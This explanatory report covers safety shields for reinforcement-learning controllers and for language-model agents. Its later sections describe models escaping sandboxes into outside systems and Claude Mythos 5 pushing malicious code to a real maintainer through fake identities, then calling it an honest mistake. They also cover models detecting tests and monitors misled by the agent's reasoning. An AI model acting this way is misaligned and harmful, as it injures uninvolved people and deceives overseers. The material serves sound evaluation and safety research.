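Suppose a reinforcement learning program trains the robot from the earlier example, awarding 10 points for stopping near the wall and deducting 100 for hitting it. At 10 m/s and 12.5 m from the wall, the controller requests constant speed. The shield brakes instead, and the robot stops half a metre from the wall. If the learning program records the requested action, it credits constant speed with the 10 points that braking earned.

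Many learning programs keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. If the shield replaces $a$ with $b$, both $r$ and $s'$ are consequences of $b$, so $Q(s,a)$ approaches $Q(s,b)$. Constant speed should be worth about −100 points here, but the program values it at 10, the same as braking.

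The controller then has no incentive to learn to brake. If the reward also deducts a point each time the controller requests braking, keeping a constant speed earns 10 points instead of 9, so the controller learns to leave the braking to the shield.

A further problem, identified in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), is that the shield prevents near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to get out of one. Once the shield is off, a small error can take the controller into a situation it has never encountered.

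A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses, so those actions never get false credit. But the controller learns nothing about the removed actions and may choose one when it becomes available. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a remedy in which the learning program gives each blocked action a negative reward without carrying it out. Controllers trained this way learned better. Once the shield was off, controllers trained with a shield but without this feedback had more safety violations than controllers that had never had a shield.

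### The study of 880 controllers

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest experiment on dependence, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They call a controller dependent if it needs the shield to behave safely and successfully. They trained neural networks on three simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The shield enforced a speed limit that dropped as the spacecraft approached.

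The team combined two ways of finding the safe set, by formula or by simulating the backup controller, with two ways of intervening, by switching to the backup or by making the small corrections of a barrier shield. This gave four types of shield. There were five training configurations:

1. No shield and no penalty.
2. No shield, but a penalty for each safety violation.
3. A shield, with no penalty for interventions. The program recorded the requested action.
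4. The same, with a penalty for each intervention.
5. A shield, with the program recording the action that the shield carried out.

The team used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. PPO learns only from the current controller's recent runs, while SAC also reuses older data. The docking tasks covered every combination of algorithm, shield type and configuration, which made 80 set-ups. The pendulum task added eight more, using both algorithms, one shield type and four of the configurations. The team trained each set-up from ten random seeds, then froze each of the 880 resulting controllers and ran it 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

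The table shows how often the PPO controllers docked successfully in two dimensions, first with the shield on and then with it off:

| Training | Switching, formula | Switching, simulation | Barrier, formula | Barrier, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 60% → 47% | 73% → 27% | 61% → 37% | 49% → 20% |
| No shield, violations penalised | 67% → 68% | 91% → 93% | 68% → 69% | 78% → 76% |
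| Shield, no penalty | 85% → 83% | 92% → 34% | 96% → 23% | 96% → 19% |
| Shield, interventions penalised | 88% → 89% | 73% → 46% | 93% → 80% | 95% → 77% |
| Shield, executed action recorded | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Without a penalty for interventions, success fell by more than half with three of the four shields. Adding the penalty reduced the drop but did not always remove it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a shield always carries a risk of dependence. They also conclude that whether dependence develops is partly chance, because controllers that differed only in their random seed turned out differently.

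A drop in success does not prove that training with a shield caused the dependence, however. The controllers in the first row had never trained with a shield, yet their success fell from 73% to 27% when the team switched off the second type of shield, because a shield helps any unsafe controller. Testing whether shielded training did harm requires comparing the shield-off results of different rows. In five of the eight docking comparisons, across two and three dimensions, controllers trained with a shield but no penalty did better without a shield than those trained with neither. They mainly lacked an incentive to behave safely, which the penalty for violations gave the controllers in the second row.

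Success rates can also hide a controller's dependence on its shield. With the formula-based switching shield, controllers trained without a penalty for interventions docked about equally well with the shield on or off. But with it off, they broke a safety rule in an average of 155 of the 230 time steps in a run, speeding most of the way and slowing down at the end. Penalising interventions cut this to about one step per run. With the other three shields, the penalised controllers still broke the rules in about 150 steps per run.

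The small penalty may explain part of this. An unshielded controller lost at least 0.1 points for each step in which it broke a rule, but a penalised controller lost only 0.001 per intervention. The penalised controllers triggered the barrier shields about 200 times per run, so they lost about 0.2 points, compared with the 1 point earned for docking. Barrier shields also intervene when there is little danger. One of them corrected the controllers in the second row in 135 steps per run, although those controllers broke a rule in only about one step per run without a shield. Penalising such interventions punishes a lot of safe behaviour. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to later work.

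In three dimensions, the penalised controllers docked about as often with the shield off as with it on for three of the shields. The fourth, a barrier shield based on simulation, prevented nearly all docking. Controllers trained with a penalty but no shield docked in 80% of runs on their own and in 3% with this shield on, so its results reflect the shield's own effect on docking more than the controllers' dependence on it.

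The pendulum gave the clearest case. Most controllers kept it upright with or without the shield, but those trained by PPO with the executed action recorded lasted all 200 steps with the shield on and only 65 on average with it off. Recording the executed action avoids false credit, but PPO treats the recorded actions as the controller's own choices, which may be why it learned so badly from the shield's actions.

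Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. But the SAC controllers docked in at most 11% of runs in any set-up, so their success rate could not fall far when the shield was removed. The team had taken its docking rewards from developers who designed them for PPO.

### Removing the shield during training

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, reached a more hopeful conclusion: controllers can learn behind a shield and remain safe after its removal. They used six grid-based tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps without knowing one's exact position. Their pre-shield was on for the first 1,000 training runs. They then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of runs with a violation, out of 5,000:

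| Training | While learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

After gradual removal, the controllers broke a safety rule in only 0.1% of runs. After sudden removal the rate was 10%, which is half that of controllers that never had a shield but still not safe. The violations during learning show the dependence more clearly. None could happen in the first 1,000 runs, so the 1,867 violations after sudden removal all came in the other 4,000, a rate of 47%. Carr and colleagues write that sudden removal leaves a controller "overly reliant" on the shield.

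The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Probably the most important difference is that Carr and colleagues let their controllers keep learning after the shield was gone, whereas Hamilton and colleagues froze theirs. Testing a frozen controller measures how much it depends on the shield at that moment, while letting it keep learning measures how well it can recover, which it does by making some of the mistakes that the shield had prevented.

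The type of shield may also have contributed. The pre-shield did not give unsafe actions false credit, whereas the shields in the docking study did unless the team penalised interventions or recorded the executed action. But given the 47% figure, a pre-shield alone is not enough to prevent dependence.

The tasks also differed. A grid offers a few moves per step, while a docking spacecraft has to control its thrust continuously. In one of the grid tasks, the shield seldom restricted the controller, so the controller had little chance to become dependent on it. Rewards were also so rare that controllers without a shield often failed to learn the task, which made them easy to outperform. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Freezing the grid controllers when the shield was removed would show how much of the difference came from continued learning.

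Gradually removing the shield also risks accidents on a real robot, because the controller learns from the unsafe actions that get through.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support the same explanation of dependence, but many never test the controller with the shield off. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested their controllers with the shield on and off. Controllers trained with a barrier shield alone did much worse with it off, while those also rewarded for requesting safe actions still worked. The team used both the shield and the reward to train a humanoid robot's controller in simulation, and the real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no shield.

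Gadipudi and colleagues trained small teams of simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding. In the final evaluation, with the shield off, controllers that had been trained with SAC behind a shield collided in 98% of runs. The researchers' method avoids false credit by learning only from the actions that the shield carried out. To supply the missing near-collisions without putting a robot in a dangerous state, it generates artificial ones, calculates what the shield would command in each, and trains the controller to imitate those commands.

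Controllers trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 runs when they used only what each robot could sense nearby. By the rule of three, their collision rate is below about 0.17%, averaged over the six set-ups tested. Controllers trained by the method of Yang and colleagues collided in up to 44% of runs in the same set-ups. But when controllers trained this way received information about the whole scene instead, they collided in up to 8% of runs, so they still need testing.

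Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far small errors can take the robots. A barrier shield lets the safety margin $h$ shrink no faster than $\alpha h$. If the controller alone never exceeds this rate by more than $\nu$, then

$$h \ge -\frac{\nu}{\alpha}$$

at all times, provided that the robots start in the safe set and the controller sets their velocities directly. With $\nu = 0.1$ m/s and $\alpha = 2$ per second, a robot could go at most 5 cm past the shield's boundary, however long it ran. If the shield keeps robots more than 5 cm further apart than necessary, they would not collide.

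Other teams kept the shield on. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) compares shielded and unshielded controllers in grid worlds with lava or an opponent patrolling a fixed route. The shielded controllers learned faster and had far fewer violations, but their shield was on throughout, so the comparison does not show which controllers would be safer without it. *FAITH* (2026) evaluates the controller and shield as one system and puts no safety term in the controller's reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains competing robots to work with the shield.

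In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) also left the shield on, but their results reveal more about how the controllers would perform alone. They deducted 100 points for each intervention while training controllers to balance pendulums and fly simulated drones. Their SAC controllers then completed the standard evaluation without triggering the shield, so those runs would have gone the same way without it. This holds only for the conditions tested. A different controller, which balanced a pole on a cart, needed the shield in 0.04% of its decisions under normal conditions and in about 14% when the simulated machine was 30% lighter.

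Dependence may be acceptable if customers always receive the controller with its shield. The shield still has to intervene more often, which raises the expected rate of harm. The controller also depends on that particular shield, so it could perform much worse than its record suggests if a developer later replaces or adjusts the shield.

### Checking after every change

A shielded test can't reveal growing dependence by itself, because the shield conceals the controller's new mistakes as well as its old ones. The team therefore has to evaluate each new version of the controller with the shield on and with it off. It should do so in simulation, before the new version goes back onto hardware:

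1. Freeze the new version so that it can't learn during the evaluation.
2. Run it from the same starting conditions with the shield on and off. Include states near the edge of the safe set, which shielded training may have left out.
3. Record task success, safety violations and interventions separately.
4. Compare the shield-off results with those of the previous version.

Step 4 separates dependence from ordinary unsafe behavior. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated runs, the old version triggers the shield in 40 and would crash in 12 without it. After retraining on shielded data, the new version triggers the shield in 38 runs and would crash in 30 without it. With the shield on, neither version crashes and the new one triggers slightly fewer interventions, so only the shield-off runs show that the controller has become more dangerous.

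Smaller changes take more runs to detect. A rise from 12 crashes to 18 in 1,000 runs could easily be chance, but a rise from 120 to 180 in 10,000 would be strong evidence of a real change. The team also has to repeat the check whenever it retrains a controller, even by the same method, because a different random seed alone can produce a controller that depends on its shield.

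## Shielded tests of software agents

A robot's shield can calculate from speed and braking force that 12 m is enough room to stop. Engineers have no such calculation for a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to choose each step of a task, then carries out that step by browsing websites, running code or sending messages. Whether an email causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Without a model that predicts this, engineers can't compute a safe set.

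The shield often has no backup action either. Blocking an email and doing nothing is usually safe for a while, but stopping an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database may leave both copies unusable. A robot that starts to turn towards a rack can also turn away again, whereas some of a software agent's actions can't be undone, such as sending a message that a stranger has since read.

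Harm can also build up from steps that look acceptable one at a time. An agent might mention a customer's town in one message, her employer in the next and her age in a third. A shield that checks each message separately could allow all three, even though together they identify her.

### Carrying robot-style shields over to language models

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) that language models need shields despite these difficulties. Roboticists don't assume that training has made a controller safe, so they shield it. Most protections for language models either use training and prompts to change the model's general tendencies or filter individual outputs. Ramnauth and colleagues say these methods lower the average risk but don't keep a long interaction within limits.

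In the Grounded Observer design, one model proposes an action and a second checks it against a set of rules. The second model can block the action, request a new one or redirect the conversation, and developers can change the rules without retraining the first model. Its designers have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming tense situations in schools.

Ramnauth and colleagues concede that their approach gives no absolute formal guarantee. The observer has to estimate how a conversation is going, and a norm such as "be empathetic" is hard to turn into a rule that software can check. They also describe a trade-off between guardrails that cover many kinds of behaviour weakly and those that cover a few strongly.

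The analogy with robots is weakest when the observer requests a new answer. A robot's backup is a separate program, whereas the new answer comes from the same model that produced the unacceptable one.

### Checking each action against written rules

ShieldAgent, which Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, designed mainly for agents that use websites, checks actions against written policies instead of equations. The shield is itself a language-model agent. Before a run, it prepares the rules:

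1. A language model extracts rules from documents such as company handbooks and translates them into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. One rule might be "never delete a record before the user has confirmed".
2. The model splits vague rules into ones that software can check and merges duplicates. Human experts can review the result.
3. The system groups the rules by the action they restrict, and learns from real or simulated data how much weight to give each rule.

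When the protected agent requests an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action, uses tools to establish the relevant facts, and runs code to check the rules. It then compares the probability $P_1$ that its rule model assigns to the situation with the action and the probability $P_0$ without it. It permits the action if

$$P_1 - P_0 \ge \varepsilon.$$

Each rule that a situation satisfies multiplies its relative probability by $e^w$, where $w$ is the rule's weight. Suppose the rule about deletion is the only one, its weight is 2, and $\varepsilon = -0.1$. If the user has not confirmed, only deleting the record breaks the rule. The probability is then about 12% with the deletion and 88% without it, a difference of −0.76, so the shield blocks the deletion. If the user has confirmed, neither option breaks the rule, the difference is zero, and the deletion goes ahead.

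If the weight is only 0.1, however, the difference for an unconfirmed deletion is −0.05, so the shield permits it. A robot's shield, by contrast, never permits an action that it detects would break a rule. Chen and colleagues weighted the rules because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and treating them all as absolute could cause many false alarms.

ShieldAgent was tested on recorded runs from six web environments. The unsafe runs came from attacks that tampered with the agent or with the pages it read. ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%, and outperformed the best earlier method by 11.3% on this benchmark. It also took 58.2% less time.

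These error rates are too high for a shield that is the only safeguard in a dangerous test. If a shield misses one demand in ten, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing at least one of 20 demands is about 88%. This estimate is rough because the 90.1% counts rules, and an action that breaks two rules needs only one detection. If the false-positive rate applies to each action, a run with 100 harmless actions would contain about five needless interventions, so nearly every long run would be censored. The benchmark also provides little evidence about an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task, without any attacker.

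### Simulated tools and isolated environments

A simulated tool doesn't carry out the action an agent requests. A program, often another language model, writes the response that the real tool would have given. For example, an email never leaves the test computer, but the agent continues as if the email had been sent. Testers can therefore see what the agent does after a harmful action, which they can't see when a shield blocks the action.

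An isolated environment, or sandbox, lets the agent use real tools but limits what they can affect. This works only if the testers set the limits correctly and the agent can't get past them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes four cases in which the limits were set incorrectly. Anthropic's Claude models were supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

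One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it only in August. An earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

In an internal test, OpenAI's models got past the limits by exploiting an unknown flaw to reach the internet, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*.

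| Safeguard | What it bounds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action check | How many dangerous actions take effect | The check misjudges an action, or several acceptable actions add up to harm |
| Simulated tools | The outside effects of every simulated action | The agent behaves differently with real tools |
| Isolated environment | Where effects can reach | The boundary has a gap, or the harm occurs inside it |

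### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity test with none of these three safeguards between the agents and the internet. The agents had to solve challenges such as finding protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents would have what a capable human attacker has. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour in released models. Isolation protected AISI's other systems but not systems outside AISI.

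AISI made 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by the intended methods. It then wrongly treated a public software project as part of the challenge, submitted malicious code to it, and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. It continued until it reached the run's text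 limit. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The last safeguard was therefore a person who had never agreed to take part in a test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The conduct began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour.

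Mistakes in the test's set-up contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, and the agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. But some agents acted this way even with correct instructions.

Mythos 5 behaved like this in nine of 43 runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A confidence interval for how often Mythos 5 behaves like this, calculated from the 43 runs, would therefore be misleading, even for this one challenge.

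### Replaying the attack

Testers can restart a software agent mid-run much more easily than a robot, because most of the information it works from is text. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A long-running agent periodically replaces its history with a summary, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The team reconstructed such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.

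The researchers removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Of the six other models in the main comparison, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that a real person would be harmed.

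A shield that asked Mythos 5 the question and enforced the answer could have stopped many of the attacks in the clarified runs. It would have helped much less in the original run, because without the clarifications the model often answered, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. One reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers' projects contain one too. The agent and its shield would then share a fault, as the guidance and collision-avoidance systems did on DART.

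A separate monitor can have the same fault if it relies on the agent's explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a different incident because the model's reasoning made the conduct look justified. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the July conduct immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

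In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The rate fell to 13% when the model's notes included a warning, before the attack began, that its actions could harm real people, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it received explicit evidence that the developers were real.

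AISI's clarifications may have had so little effect because its replays started after the model had prepared the code. A warning also works only if the agent follows it, so it can't replace a shield that blocks the action.

To find out whether the conduct was peculiar to one challenge, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, with two to five runs per scenario. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not:

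| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

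GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's score is weaker evidence of restraint because the model might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Obstacles in the environment and limits on a run's length can censor the run just as a shield does. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate could be higher than 8%.

### When the agent recognises the test

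A controller that steers a robot receives distances and speeds, which seldom reveal whether a run is a test. A language-model agent can often tell that it is in a test, and may then act differently. If it believes it is in a simulation where nobody will be hurt, it may attack more readily, and the test will overstate the danger. The test may also understate the danger, because an agent that recognises that its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual.

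Järviniemi and colleagues measured both by reading the models' reasoning in the 100 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that its tools' responses were fabricated in 89% of runs. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although its attacks broke the task's rules even if the targets were simulated.

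Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the scenario might be a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. When the team asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified this purpose in 45% of cases. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, were much more likely to suspect such a test. They may be better aligned, or only better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have contributed to the difference, while AISI can't rule out that the models recognised the test.

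Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without a violation, but in 240 of them it suspects that its conduct is being tested. By the rule of three, all 300 runs together would rule out violation rates above about 1%. If the testers disregard the 240, the remaining 60 rule out only rates above about 5%. Even those 60 may include runs in which the agent recognised the test without writing it down.

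An agent's claim to be in a simulation is also poor evidence that it is in one. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in 0.76% of genuine internal use, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation. They therefore advise testers to take harmful conduct seriously even when the agent says that nothing is real.

More convincing simulations can make it harder for an agent to recognize that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated deployments that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real ones. A shield can make a test easier to recognize, because an agent whose actions keep failing for no obvious reason may infer that someone is supervising it. Running the shield in shadow mode, where it logs actions without blocking them, avoids this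 clue but is safe only where simulation or isolation already contains the effects of those actions.

### Realism and containment

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in progress and reassessed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In August, AISI planned for the monitoring to flag or block actions outside a test's scope as they happen, so the monitoring could act as a shield. AISI also planned to check that each task has a permitted solution. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

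Containment can also keep an agent from facing the choice that testers want to observe. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, and the test might have shown only that it failed the challenge. Testers could restore the choice by giving the agent a copy of a software-sharing site with simulated maintainers. This resembles replacing the robot's wall with a foam barrier, but it works only if the agent responds to the copy as it would to the real site.

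Diario TI recommends increasing realism in stages. Testers would start with simulated networks and artificial targets, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and a human to approve sensitive actions. Human approval suits irreversible actions, but it slows the run, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless requests may miss a dangerous one.

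### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act may already limit such tests. It exempts research, testing and development on an AI model before its release, but not "testing in real world conditions". It is debatable whether the exemption covers a cybersecurity test whose agents reach external systems.

The Act defines real-world testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A company could argue that it was running a simulation and that its agents reached real systems only by accident. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, could reply that the agents did affect real systems and that the exemption ends once a model is on the market.

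The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's wording alone is not enough to decide between the arguments.
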